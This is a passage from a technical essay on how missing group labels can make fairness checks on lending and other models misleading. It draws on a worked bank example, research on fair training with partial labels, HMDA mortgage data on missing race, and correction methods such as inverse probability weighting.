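Even faithful observability does not make the check reliable by itself. Suppose a bank has records for 5,000 people in each of two groups. It knows the group of 3,750 people in group a and 1,250 in group b, and approves 80% of each. It does not know the group of the rest, and approves 20% of those in each group. The approval rates are equal across groups within each set of records, but overall the bank approves 65% of group a and 35% of group b, because more of group a is in the set with the higher approval rate. Jiang and Ding similarly warn that when the odds ratios among selected and unselected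 people are equal, they may not match the odds ratio for everyone.

Tu and colleagues exclude this case by also assuming that missingness does not influence the other variables and that the data satisfy *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. An auditor who treats a pass on the known-group check as evidence about the whole population needs all of these assumptions, or similar ones, to hold.

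### How plausible the assumption is

There is a respectable argument for assuming that effects do not cancel. They cancel exactly only if the true odds ratio is one divided by the selection odds ratio, which has probability zero if the strengths of the effects are set independently of each other. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) cites a proof that exact cancellation has probability zero in two broad classes of causal systems.

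The argument is weaker for audits, for three reasons. One is that a near tie is enough to pass an audit. The same paper notes that near-violations are surprisingly common in samples of realistic size. According to *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012), they also become more common as a graph gains loops, meaning paths that lead back to their starting point when the direction of the arrows is ignored. The bank's graph has one, from A through the channel, O, h and the savings account back to A.

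Some simple mechanisms also violate faithfulness even with unlimited data. The standard example is an exclusive-or rule, where something happens if exactly one of two conditions holds. The bank's forms follow a probabilistic version of the opposite rule, where people usually answer if both conditions hold (approved and online) or neither does (refused and at a branch), and usually don't otherwise.

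The most serious objection to the probability-zero argument is that it does not apply to a quantity that someone has optimised. In a medical study, nobody has adjusted variables like blood pressure and smoking to make a test come out a certain way, but a developer may adjust the model h until the known-group gap disappears.

The data cannot show whether missingness is ignorable or whether it makes the check misleading, because either test would require the missing group values. Witte and colleagues say that their condition for recovering a causal graph cannot be verified from data either.

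One way to avoid a misleading result is to claim an independence only for the complete records in which it was found. Strobl, Visweswaran and Spirtes (2017), in *Fast Causal Inference with Non-Random Missingness by Test-Wise Deletion*, treat missing values as a form of selection and use an algorithm whose conclusions already allow for selection. The algorithm therefore does not extend the independence to everyone else.

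### Why ignorable missingness is not enough

Ignorability is a condition on people with the same X and Y, but the check requires a different condition, such as independence of O and A among people with the same h. Ignorability can hold when that condition fails, because h is a summary of X that omits some of its information. At the bank, h omits the channel, so among all approved people the recording rate is 78% in group a and 42% in group b.

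Suppose the representation h includes both savings account and channel. Whether an applicant's group is recorded then depends only on h. In the known-group records, 46% of group a are online applicants with an account, compared with 21% of group b, so the check correctly fails the model. If the bank drops the channel from h, the check passes a model that still has a 30-point gap.

Whether the check is sound therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset. Suppose the bank's forms stay the same, but the model approves everyone who applies online and refuses everyone who applies at a branch. Every applicant is then either approved online or refused at a branch, the two situations where 90% of people answer. The group data is now missing completely at random, so the check gives the correct approval rates of 80% and 20%. Validating the check on this model would give an auditor no reason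 to trust it on the next.

The same thing happens when the records are fixed and only the model changes. In their simulation, Goldstein and colleagues always record the sensitive attribute A when the best invariant representation is high and another combination of the features, correlated with A, is low. Otherwise they record A 20% of the time. This rule uses only the features, so the missingness is ignorable, and the check would be reliable for a representation that kept all the features. But the best invariant representation leaves out the second combination, so the check wrongly finds that it depends on A.

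Reducing a score to a yes-or-no decision can discard enough information to make the check misleading. Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*, study cases where missingness depends on the severity of someone's depression, but the analysis uses only whether they meet the threshold for a diagnosis. The odds ratio is then biased, though only slightly unless the dependence is strong, whereas it would be unbiased if missingness depended on the diagnosis itself. When severity also interacted with the exposure, the bias in the logarithm of the odds ratio grew from 7% with 20% of outcomes missing to 34% with 80% missing. Similarly, a lender's check on approvals can go wrong if applicants with very high scores report their group more often than those who only just qualify.

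The check can fail even when the data still contain the information it needs. Goel and colleagues separate quantities that a simple calculation gets wrong from those that no calculation can recover. In their lending data, whole records are missing for people whom an earlier lender refused. If that lender's decisions used only recorded features, we can recover the repayment rate among people with given features, but not how common those features are among all applicants. If a human made the decisions and also used unrecorded information that affects repayment, we can't recover the repayment rate either. Their example of unrecorded information is a judge seeing whether a defendant's family has come to the trial.

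The bank has everyone's features and outcomes and is missing only some people's groups. If the missingness is ignorable and positivity holds, the bank can use the records with known groups to estimate the proportion of each group among people with the same features and outcome, and those proportions also apply to people whose group is unknown.

### Diagnostics that miss the problem

Bartlett and colleagues recommend fitting a logistic regression to see which of the complete variables predict whether a value is missing. They tried this on 16,327 British flight crew, 643 of whom had no body mass index on file. Age, sex, flying hours and type of route predicted whether it was missing, but later death did not once the regression accounted for the other variables. They concluded that dropping the incomplete records was probably harmless for estimating how flying hours relate to death.

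An auditor at the bank who did the same with O would find nothing. The recording rate is 54.6% for each decision and in each channel, so a logistic regression with separate terms for decision and channel would give both terms a coefficient of exactly zero. The missingness would look completely random, and the auditor would probably trust the check.

Adding a term for the combination of decision and channel gives a very different result. The odds of answering are 9 to 1 in two of the four combinations and 3 to 7 in the other two, so the odds ratio for the interaction is 441. But the auditor has to think of including this term, and Gkatzionis and colleagues observe that researchers often leave interactions out when they model selection to correct for it. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, plus combinations of three or more.

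Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They warn that associations can cancel so that a harmful pattern looks harmless, and they recommend using knowledge of how the data came about. At the bank, refused online applicants get an emailed survey, while refused branch applicants sit down with an adviser. Someone who knew this could have predicted the interaction without fitting a model.

That knowledge becomes essential if the bank does not store the channel. The applicants, their answers and the known-group table would not change, but the missingness would become non-ignorable, because O would depend on the group even among people with identical records. The auditor could then only compare the 54.6% figure for approved applicants with the 54.6% figure for refused ones.

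## What happens to a model trained to pass the check?

Training a model to pass the known-group check can make it less invariant. Training does not penalize any dependence on A that the selection hides, so the model keeps that dependence whenever it helps to predict Y. The resulting model also loses the main practical benefit of invariance, which is accuracy that holds up when the link between A and Y changes.

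### The objective and its optimum

For equalized odds, Goldstein and colleagues start from an objective that training maximises over h:

log P(Y | h) − λ × [MMD among people with Y = 0 + MMD among people with Y = 1]

The first term, averaged over the records, rewards the model for giving a high probability to the outcome that occurred. λ is the weight on the penalty. When the group is missing from some records, the developer can still compute the first term on every record, but computes each MMD only on records with O = 1.

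If λ is large, training favors the most accurate model among those with a penalty of about zero. Computing the penalty only on records whose group is known changes which models qualify.

Suppose the bank trains a new model on the records of its 10,000 applicants. The old decisions and the channel already determined whose group is on file, so O no longer changes with the model. Suppose 80% of applicants with a savings account would repay and 40% of those without one would, regardless of group or channel, and the bank knows which applicants would repay. To simplify the arithmetic, let the first term be accuracy and the penalty be for demographic parity, which needs only one MMD.

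The most accurate rule approves everyone with an account. It classifies 70% of applicants correctly but has the same 30-point gap in approval rates. The most accurate rule that satisfies parity also approves a random two-thirds of the online applicants without an account. Most of these applicants belong to group a, so approving them brings both groups' approval rates to 69.7%, but it lowers accuracy to 66.1%. Training would arrive at this rule if the parity penalty were computed on all the records and were large enough.

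The table shows what happens as the bank withdraws those extra approvals.

| Online applicants without an account who are approved | True gap (b ahead) | Gap in known-group records (a ahead) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 0 points | 16.5 points | 66.1% |
| One-third | 15 points | 8.2 points | 68.0% |
| None | 30 points | 0 points | 70.0% |

Moving down the table, away from the invariant rule, lowers the known-group penalty and raises accuracy, so training ends at the bottom row for every value of λ. A developer who suspected a problem and raised λ would get the same model again. The training log would look excellent, with a penalty of zero and no loss of accuracy.

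Replacing the penalty with an adversary would not help, because on the known-group records even the best adversary does no better than chance.

### Why accuracy no longer carries over

The promise of stable accuracy concerns a family of populations that differ only in how A relates to Y:

P_D(X, Y, A) = P(Y) × P_D(A | Y) × P(X | Y, A)

The label D marks the one factor that can change from one population to another. Goldstein and colleagues prove that if h is independent of A given Y, a model that predicts Y from h has the same expected log-likelihood throughout the family. The proof has four steps:

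1. The model computes h from X, and every population has the same P(X | Y, A). So every population also has the same P(h | Y, A).
2. By independence, P(h | Y, A) = P(h | Y) in the training population. Step 1 carries this over to the others.
3. In any population, P_D(h | Y) is the average of P(h | Y, A = a) over the groups, weighted by P_D(A = a | Y). By step 2 the quantities being averaged are all equal, so changing the weights has no effect.
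4. Every population therefore has the same P(h | Y) and the same P(Y), and so the same joint distribution of h and Y. Any measure of performance that depends only on h and Y, including accuracy, stays the same.

A model that passes the known-group check satisfies P(h | Y, A, O = 1) = P(h | Y, O = 1), but step 2 requires P(h | Y, A) = P(h | Y) across all records. P(h | Y, A) can still differ between groups, and if it does, the average in step 3 changes with the weights.

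The bank's account-only rule passes the checks for both parity and equalized odds. Among known-group records, it approves 66.7% of repayers and 25% of defaulters in both groups. But among all applicants, it approves 51.9% of repayers in group a and 78.8% in group b, along with 15.2% of defaulters in group a and 38.2% in group b.

Now suppose the bank uses this rule in another city. As before, 60% of applicants would repay, but group a makes up 90% of the repayers (up from 45% in the original data) and 10% of the defaulters (down from 57.5%). The rule's accuracy falls from 70% to 58%, so the bank would do better by approving everybody.

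### Three experiments

Goldstein and colleagues tested this kind of training on data that included every person's A. They hid some of the values and compared models trained with no penalty, with a penalty on known-group records, and with a penalty on the full data. In each experiment, A and Y were strongly linked in the training data, but the link changed in the test data, so a model that relied on A should do badly there.

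In the simulation, Y is a coin toss, and A equals Y for 90% of people in training but 10% in the test. The two features are Y − A and Y + A, each with random noise. Their average cancels A and is the best invariant predictor of Y. The recording rule described earlier depends jointly on this average and on a combination of the features that tracks A.

**Textured digits.** Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST on one of two background textures, and A is the texture. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, and texture predicts it better in training. They always recorded the texture for dark images labelled 1, and recorded it 20% of the time for other images. Darkness is related to texture, so whether A is recorded is also related to A itself.

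The intensive care task is to predict from demographics and first-day measurements whether a patient will stay longer than 2.5 days. The data come from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. A is whether the record describes the patient as white. The researchers split the patients so that A and Y mostly disagree in the training set and mostly agree in the test set. For patients not recorded as male, they kept A with probability 0.2.

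The table gives test accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| | No penalty | Known-group penalty | Full-data penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.01 |
| Textured digits | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.17 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Intensive care | 0.64 ± 0.00 | 0.64 ± 0.00 | 0.66 ± 0.00 |

The known-group penalty helped a lot in the first two experiments. In the simulation, it gained 10 points, compared with 13 for the full-data penalty, and reduced the true MMD from 0.21 to 0.05. So the bank, where the penalty achieves nothing, is not a typical case.

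The remaining dependence still mattered, and it was hard to detect from training accuracy, which was 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86 for the three models in the simulation. A heavier penalty did not fix the problem. With λ = 5 instead of 1, the full-data model scored 0.84 in training and 0.83 in the test, which is close to the equality in the proof, but the known-group model scored 0.85 and 0.78.

The result on the digits is less certain than the table might suggest. The known-group model scored 11 points below the full-data model, but the standard deviation was 17 points over three runs, so the gap is about one standard error. The experiment does show that the known-group penalty was unreliable. The full-data model's scores hardly varied and were close to the 75% that the digit's shape allows.

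On the clinical data the difference is only two points. That may be because whether a patient's race was recorded depended on sex, which distorts the check only to the extent that the share of men varies jointly with h and race. The full-data MMD is also hard to estimate because the strong link between A and Y leaves few patients in some combinations of the two, so Goldstein and colleagues used batches of 4,000 patients.

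In all three experiments, the researchers chose which values to hide, and they designed the simulation's rule to make the check fail. The results therefore show that selective recording can harm a model, but not how often it does. A known-group penalty also uses fewer records as well as unrepresentative ones, and the paper reports no run with the same number of values deleted at random, so the experiments do not separate these two possible causes. Selection probably accounts for much of the loss in the first two experiments, because corrected penalties came close to the full-data results without any additional group labels. The reported MMDs all use the complete data, so they do not show whether the known-group models would have passed the known-group check.

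### The adversary's records

Beutel and colleagues had found earlier that the records used for the fairness term determine which kind of fairness a model learns. Their example is a model that should flag dangerous content regardless of topic. If the adversary trains on both dangerous and harmless content, the model learns to remove the topic from h, which gives demographic parity. If the adversary trains only on harmless content, the model learns only to treat harmless content equally across topics, and h can still carry topic-specific signs of danger, such as particular slurs.

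In their experiments, a model predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate. The gap between men and women was 19.1 points in the rate of positive predictions, 10.8 points in accuracy among low earners and 5.9 points in accuracy among high earners. The accuracy gap in each income group shrank most when the adversary was trained on that group. Using both groups helped on every measure.

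The full data were 67% male. Adversaries trained on equal numbers of men and women improved fairness more than those trained on the original mix, and their results varied less over ten runs, but they also reduced accuracy more.

Beutel and colleagues found that 500 records were enough to have an effect. This suggests that a developer who has to pay for group data could gain more from a modest random sample of applicants, carefully followed up, than from thousands of answers from whoever chose to reply. But the 500 records were selected by sex and income. Within each income class, this selection depends only on the group, so the check remains correct. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when people choose whether to reply, and 500 misleading records could presumably influence a model too.

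A small sample does not work with every method, either. In the *FairSplit* test, fairness training lost most of its effect when 70% of the labels were missing. The model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose from 80.4 with every label to 84.4, almost the same as the 84.5 of a model with no fairness training.

One likely reason for the difference is how each method supplies labelled records. Beutel and colleagues gave the adversary its own stream of records and reused them many times, so it always had a full batch. The *FairSplit* test had fewer usable labels in each batch and kept the same penalty weights.

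### Newer methods for partly recorded groups

Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, compared several ways to train when some group labels are missing. One was to assign each unknown-group record a random group, drawn according to how common the groups are among people with the same outcome. They prove that this gives the same measured gap as using the known-group records alone. So when the prediction term uses every record, this method is equivalent to penalizing the gap on known-group records only. On two sets of face photographs, it rarely hurt accuracy, but fairness deteriorated sharply as group labels became scarcer.

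Discarding the unknown-group records altogether was often worse. On one of the photograph sets, with group labels for 10% of the records, a model trained this way was less fair than a model trained on all the records with no fairness term. So training only on known-group records can make a model less fair just because there are too few labels, even without a selection effect.

As a remedy, Jung and colleagues propose predicting the missing groups with a second model and assigning random groups where the prediction is uncertain. With 10% of the labels, this raised accuracy by 8.23 points and reduced the gap by 8.75 points compared with discarding records.

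Several later methods also fill in the missing groups:

- Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, predict them and then train for good performance in the worst-off group. Their method beat ones that use no group labels even when only 1% to 33% of the records had them.
- *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) gives a record more weight in the fairness term when its predicted group is more certain.
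- *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) sorts records into clusters and gives each cluster the group most common among its labelled members.

These methods all learn from the records whose group is known, so it matters which records those are, but the experiments mostly vary how many there are. Jung and colleagues kept a set share of the group labels, down to 10% on one photograph set and 1% on the other. The *FairSplit* test dropped between 10% and 70% of the labels, and *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* kept between 75% and 5%. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025), which applies its constraints to whichever attributes are present, reports a test with 1% of one attribute's values missing at random.

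Two papers state this limitation. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) assumes that labels are missing completely at random and leaves more realistic assumptions to future work. *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes* (2023) assumes values missing at random in its experiments and warns that its algorithm may behave differently when they are not. The habit of counting missing labels without asking why they are missing extends to the survey of the field by Wang and colleagues. It sorts methods by whether group data are "partially" or "completely" missing, and its summary table has no column for the cause.

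Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested selective recording in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*. They hid group membership for 40% of one group and 80% of the other, then repeated the experiment with 20% and 40%, and with 10% and 20%. Their method estimates these rates while it learns to predict the outcome and the missing groups. It generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than the competing methods on census data and celebrity photographs.

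In this test, however, whether a record's group is known depends only on the group itself, so the check stays correct. A plain penalty on the known-group records would use less data but would still train the model toward invariance. The test can show whether a method copes with scarce and unbalanced labels, but not whether it copes with a misleading check.

The model of missing data in Jiang and colleagues' method has the same restriction, because it allows each group only one rate of missingness. At the bank, that rate is 45.4% in both groups, so even a perfect estimate would show neither a difference between the groups nor the interaction between group and decision that makes the check fail.

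The method's estimates also varied in accuracy. For sex in the census data, it came close when the true missing rates were 40% and 80%, estimating 43% and 86%. When the true rates were 20% and 40%, it estimated 32% and 35%, so it missed most of the difference between the groups.

In Tomar's audit experiments, selective recording also depended on the group alone. Another limit is that Tomar hid group labels only during training and evaluated the models with the complete labels. An institution with missing group data would have to evaluate its models with the incomplete labels too.

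Any of these experiments could easily include a harder test. Researchers who already have complete labels could delete some of them at rates that depend jointly on the group and on a feature the model uses, as Goldstein and colleagues did in their simulation. They could then compare the known-group gap with the true one, and repeat the training with the same number of labels deleted at random to separate the effect of selection from that of having less data.

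## Is group data missing at random in real records?

Race is not missing completely at random in US mortgage applications, which offer unusually detailed evidence. Applications that don't record race differ from the rest in income, loan size and, for some kinds of loan, denial rate. The published comparisons look at one variable at a time, so they don't show whether the missingness is ignorable or whether it makes the known-group check misleading.

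The evidence comes from data collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA). Since a 1989 amendment, lenders have had to report each application, their decision and the applicant's race. Regulators use the data to look for discrimination. *Missing Race Data in HMDA* (Dietrich, 2001) reports that most analyses dropped applications with no race recorded, which makes those analyses known-group checks.

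### How race goes missing from a mortgage application

If someone applies in person and declines to state their race, the lender must try to fill it in from the applicant's appearance or surname. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explains that this duty does not cover applications made online, by mail or by phone. For those, the lender reports that the applicant did not provide the information.

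So the observation indicator O means something different for branch and online applications. An applicant who declines to state their race at a branch usually has O = 1, because a loan officer records a guess, while one who declines online has O = 0. If one group applies online more often, its records will lack race more often, even if both groups are equally willing to answer.

Dietrich, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, traced the growth of missing race data through the 1990s. The table covers conventional loans, meaning those without government insurance. The last two columns count only applications where race was missing because the applicant applied remotely and did not give it.

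| | Race missing, 1993 | Race missing, 1999 | Missing from remote applications, 1993 | Missing from remote applications, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home purchase | 11.4% | 19.1% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| Home improvement | 16.9% | 31.9% | 14.3% | 29.8% |
| Refinance | 12.0% | 38.8% | 6.0% | 30.2% |

Remote applications account for 24 points of the 27-point rise in refinancing. First Union, a bank that pursued internet lending aggressively, had no race data for nearly 90% of its applications in 1999.

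The code for a remote application appears only where race is missing. The data therefore don't show how many remote applicants reported their race, so they can't be used to compare response rates across channels. The same problem arises when a bank does not store the channel, which makes otherwise ignorable missingness non-ignorable.

Race also goes missing for reasons that have little to do with the applicant. Brokers handled about half of all mortgages at the time, but HMDA did not cover brokers, so some forwarded applications to lenders without the applicant's race. Lenders may also leave out race for loans they buy from other lenders. These purchased loans inflate the rates of missing race in the table. Without them, the 1999 rates are about 12% for home purchase and 34% for refinancing.

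### Denial rates with and without race

Dietrich checked whether race was missing systematically by comparing applications that stated it with those that did not, excluding purchased loans because the buyer had not made the credit decision. With millions of applications, almost every difference was statistically significant, so the sizes of the differences are more informative than their significance. In each pair of 1999 figures below, the first is for applications that state race.

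| | Denied | Loan made | Withdrawn | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home purchase | 29%, 28% | 53%, 44% | 6%, 13% | $62,000, $72,000 |
| Home improvement | 27%, 40% | 59%, 31% | 3%, 16% | $60,000, $58,000 |
| Refinance | 19%, 34% | 56%, 24% | 12%, 24% | $67,000, $57,000 |

Among applicants for home purchase loans, those with no recorded race had higher incomes and were denied slightly less often than those whose race was recorded. Among applicants for refinancing, those with no recorded race had lower incomes and were denied much more often. An adjustment developed on one kind of loan could therefore be wrong for another, even in the same year.

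Combining these percentages with the number of applications gives recording rates. In refinancing, lenders had race on file for about 82% of the loans they made but only 52% of the applications they denied. In home purchase, the figures were 90% and 89%.

Comparing denial rates between records with and without race cannot detect whether recording depends on an interaction between the decision and the group. The bank in the running example records the group for 54.6% of both approved and refused applicants, yet its known-group check misses a 30-point gap. Dietrich suggests that missing race may not be related to the lender's decision in the home purchase data, since applicants without race mostly differ in withdrawing more often, perhaps to shop around, but those figures cannot rule out such an interaction.

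The refinance figures are more worrying, but they don't determine the error either. Suppose, with invented group figures, that four in five denied applicants belong to group a. The overall recording rate of 52% among denials could then mean that lenders record race for 55% of denied applicants in group a and 40% in group b, or for 49% and 64%. If lenders record race for 82% of the loans they make in each group, the selection odds ratio is 0.73 in the first case and 1.31 in the second. A true odds ratio of 2 in favour of group a would appear as 1.45 or 2.61.

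Dietrich drew two conclusions about fair lending examinations. One was that gaps in denial rates might be understated. This is plausible for gaps measured in percentage points, and it doesn't even require an interaction. If lenders deny 20% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, and record race at 82% and 52% as above in both groups, the known-group denial rates are 13.7% and 25.5%. A 15-point gap shrinks to 12. (An examiner who divides one rate by the other would see the disparity grow slightly, from 1.75 to 1.86.)

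The study also concluded that statistical models of lenders' decisions might overstate the effect of race, because missing race was associated both with denial and, apparently, with minority applicants. Those two associations are not enough to show overstatement. If the effects of decision and race on whether race is recorded multiply, the odds ratio is unaffected, and if they add, Jiang and Ding's result implies that the known-group odds ratio is too small. The odds ratio would exaggerate white applicants' advantage only if denial reduced recording by a larger proportion among white applicants than among Black applicants, which the study did not measure.

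### Recent rates

The CFPB's *2023 Mortgage Market Activity and Trends* (2024) gives more recent figures for first mortgages on borrowers' main homes. Race or ethnicity was missing for 15.6% of home purchase loans in 2023, up from 12.0% in 2018, and for 19.1% of refinance loans, up from 16.3%.

The share of refinance loans with race missing barely changed between 1999 and 2023. Race was missing for about 18% of conventional refinance loans made in 1999. The higher 1999 figure, 38.8%, is not comparable with the 2023 figure because it includes applications and purchased loans, while the 2023 figure covers only loans that the reporting lender made. For home purchase, the comparable 1999 figure is about 10%, which suggests that the data have become worse. These comparisons are approximate because the definitions differ slightly.

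An audit of approvals needs data on both loans made and applications denied, so a missing-data rate for loans alone is not enough. In 1999, race was missing from nearly half of the denied refinance applications but from less than a fifth of the loans.

Lenders differ greatly in how often they report demographic information. The CFPB found that half of them report it on at least 94.3% of their records, counting only applications that ended in a loan, a denial or an offer the applicant turned down. The worst tenth leave it out 4.4 times as often as the median lender. Lenders with unusually low reporting rates tend to be large, and they supplied 79% of the records without demographic information from 2018 to 2022. A check that pools all lenders' records with known demographics therefore gives too little weight to applicants at these lenders, whatever the lenders' approval gaps.

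Loan officers probably never asked for some of the missing answers. In 2022, more than 7,000 loan officers reported that applicants had not provided demographic information in at least 95% of their applications, which the CFPB considers implausible. In November 2023, it fined Bank of America $12 million for routinely skipping the questions and then reporting that applicants had declined to answer.

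This affects how an auditor should interpret O. A code that attributes missing data to the applicant may reflect a loan officer's habits, and loan officers can also influence whether an application succeeds. Someone who knows only that "applicants declined" might look for a reason in the applicants' attitudes and miss that recording and the decision may be linked through the officer's influence on both.

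### Who leaves the question blank

People have made opposite guesses about which applicants withhold their race. Dietrich suggested that minority applicants might withhold it for fear that lenders would use it against them. Others assumed that applicants who did not answer were more likely to be white.

Dietrich tested the question indirectly by comparing US counties from 1993 to 1998. Counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations had a higher share of loan applications with no race recorded, after adjustment for factors such as income, education and unemployment. For refinancing, that share was about 1.8 percentage points higher in counties where the Black share of the population was 10 percentage points higher. For home purchase, the difference was only a third of a percentage point.

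This is weak evidence about individuals. White applicants in those counties could be the ones leaving race out. Dietrich also notes that the models do not account for creditworthiness, so they may only reflect a tendency for riskier applications to lack information on race. Dietrich cites an earlier study of ten metropolitan areas, which found that the applications missing this information were spread fairly evenly across racial groups.

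More recent evidence is also mixed. *The Critical Need to Address Missing Data in HMDA*, from the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a US nonprofit, examines the 2021 records. It suggests that applications with no recorded race have about the same racial composition as the others. But it also reports that applicants with no recorded race had an average income of $180,000, compared with $157,000 for Asian applicants, the next highest group, and paid lower interest relative to the market. It suggests that this group may therefore include a larger share of white and Asian borrowers than the rest.

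The same analysis offers some evidence that people are willing to answer. Since 2018, applicants who are Hispanic, Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander have been able to give a more specific origin, and 65% of those eligible did so in 2021. NCRC infers that high rates of missing data at particular lenders probably result from how those lenders ask. The CFPB's findings support that inference, but the 65% figure has its own selection problem, because applicants who leave the whole question blank cannot be counted as eligible. The figure therefore covers only people who had already disclosed something.

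### The decision to drop records without race

In October 2024, NCRC stopped counting loans without demographic data when it calculates each racial group's share of lending. Richardson (2024), in *NCRC Mortgage Market Analysis*, explains that counting them distorts comparisons with the census, which has no category for people of unknown race. Richardson also found that these borrowers tend to be richer, borrow more, and have smaller loans relative to the value of their homes. Because they are not comparable with other borrowers, Richardson recommends separating them before any analysis by race.

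That last argument is a reason to keep borrowers whose group data is missing. They are known to differ from other borrowers in ways that affect lending decisions, so leaving them out could do more harm than it would if they resembled everyone else.

Richardson gave *Fortune* a different reason. Del Castillo (2024) reports in *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* that Richardson said loans without data "likely reflect racial diversity more accurately than previously thought" and concluded that excluding them was correct. The differences in income, loan size and pricing in the NCRC report do not establish this, since none of them reveals a borrower's race.

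If the claim is true anyway, dropping the records is fine for NCRC's purpose. In 2023, Hispanic borrowers received 16.5% of the home purchase loans with data, and if they received the same share of the others, 16.5% is the right overall figure. The figure also changes fairly little if the claim is false. If 12% of the loans lack data and the Hispanic share among those is only half as large, the overall figure falls to about 15.5%. That one-point difference would still matter to a reader interested in the reported rise from 14.9% in 2021, since it is most of the increase.

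A fairness check needs more than the right mix of groups. In the running example, the bank has group labels for 2,730 people in group a and 2,730 in group b, and lacks them for another 2,270 in each group. Both sets are half group a and half group b, so the known-group records have a representative mix. Yet they show no gap in approval rates, while the gap is 66 points among the unknown-group records and the true gap across all records is 30 points.

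The check doesn't need a representative mix of groups either. In the earlier case, where recording depends only on the group, at 80% for group a and 40% for group b, the check is exactly right even though group a makes up two-thirds of the known-group records and only a quarter of the rest.

So the argument from racial mix supports an estimate of who gets loans, but it should not be used for a test of whether lenders treat groups equally. NCRC has kept its rule. *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (Richardson, 2026) lists it among the methods for NCRC's analysis of 2025 lending.

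More than 90% of purchased loans lacked demographic data in 2023, mostly because HMDA lets the buyer omit it. An audit of lending decisions can sensibly leave these records out, since the lender that approved the loan should have reported the borrower's race. But Richardson estimates that over 500,000 of the 1.4 million purchased loans appear in the data only as purchases, so the audit misses the original decisions on those loans.

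### Evidence that missing data matter less

Some experiments suggest that the pattern of missing data has little effect on fairness, but most of them study records where everyone's group is known and other values are missing.

In *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues examined three public datasets, covering US census records, criminal defendants in Florida, and passengers on the *Titanic*. In all three, a standard test rejected the hypothesis that values were missing completely at random. The missing values were in ordinary features, such as occupation, which about 6% of the 48,842 census records lack. Gaps between groups were usually smaller among records with missing values than among complete records.

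If that pattern held generally, dropping incomplete records would make data look less fair than they are, whereas in the bank example the dropped records contain the whole gap. But Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), who later reported the same finding in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques on Fairness*, question this interpretation. People in the incomplete records might rarely get the good outcome whichever group they belong to, which leaves less room for a gap. For example, rates of 30% and 20% differ by 10 points, while rates of 6% and 4% differ by only 2, although the ratio is the same.

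Bhatti and colleagues ran experiments on three datasets about credit, criminal justice and income. They deleted values from features that strongly predict the outcome, using all three kinds of missingness. They then dropped the incomplete records or filled the gaps with simple estimates, trained several kinds of model, and measured differences between groups in positive predictions, true positive rates and false positive rates. The kind of missingness had no significant effect on fairness. The choice of model and the way of handling the gaps both mattered, and dropping incomplete records gave the fairest results on average.

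This evidence is useful to a developer whose features have missing values. It doesn't apply to the known-group check, because the study assumes that the sensitive attribute is recorded for everyone. Findings on missing features also conflict. Bhatti and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zhang and Long, which found that the fairness of predictions did depend on why data were missing.

Tomar's audit benchmark comes closer, because it hides the group labels themselves. It uses four tasks built from US census survey data, such as predicting income and employment. An automated audit compares five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommends one. Tomar ran the audit with different data splits and random seeds, ten ways of hiding labels, and four criteria for choosing the best method, which gave 22,400 comparisons with an audit that had all the labels.

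Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of these comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present but a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. But hiding more labels did change the recommendation more often, from 20.1% of the time when 80% of labels remained to 42.2% when a random 10% remained.

Selective hiding made little further difference. In the harshest selective setting, where the largest group kept about 10% of its labels and the others kept far fewer, recommendations changed 44.6% of the time. Even the small increase over 42.2% may come from having fewer labels overall.

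With no labels, the rate reached 60.2%, which seems to exceed the effect of a rerun. But without group labels, two of the five methods produce exactly the same model as ordinary training. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the rate fell to 43.7%.

These results are a good reason not to blame missing labels for every unstable audit. Tomar also identifies a weakness in the comparison. The hidden-label audits reused the records from the complete-label audits they were compared with, while each rerun drew a new sample. The 53.8% therefore includes ordinary variation between samples, and a rerun on fixed records would probably have changed fewer recommendations.

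As noted earlier, Tomar evaluated the models with complete labels, which is the more important limit for the known-group check. The audit's recommendation also depended on those labels. An auditor at the bank who had them would see the 30-point gap immediately.

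## Can the check be corrected when missingness depends only on recorded data?

If the missingness is ignorable and positivity holds, the bank can recover the true gap from the records it already has. The three standard ways to do this each rely on at least one statistical model, and a wrong model can bring back the original error.

In symbols, the two assumptions are

P(O = 1 | X, Y, A) = P(O = 1 | X, Y)

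P(O = 1 | X, Y) > 0

The corrections use two probabilities:

- G = P(O = 1 | X, Y), the chance that a record with these features and this outcome states the group
- m = P(A = a | X, Y), the chance that the person on the record belongs to group a

The bank can estimate G from all its records, since it always knows whether a group is on file. It can estimate m only from records where the group is known, but under ignorability that estimate also applies to the rest.

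### Weighting the known-group records

If 30% of people with a certain kind of record state their group, each one who does can stand in for 1/0.3, or about 3.3, people. *Inverse probability weighting* uses only the records with a known group and gives each a weight of 1/G, where G is the probability that a record of that kind has a known group.

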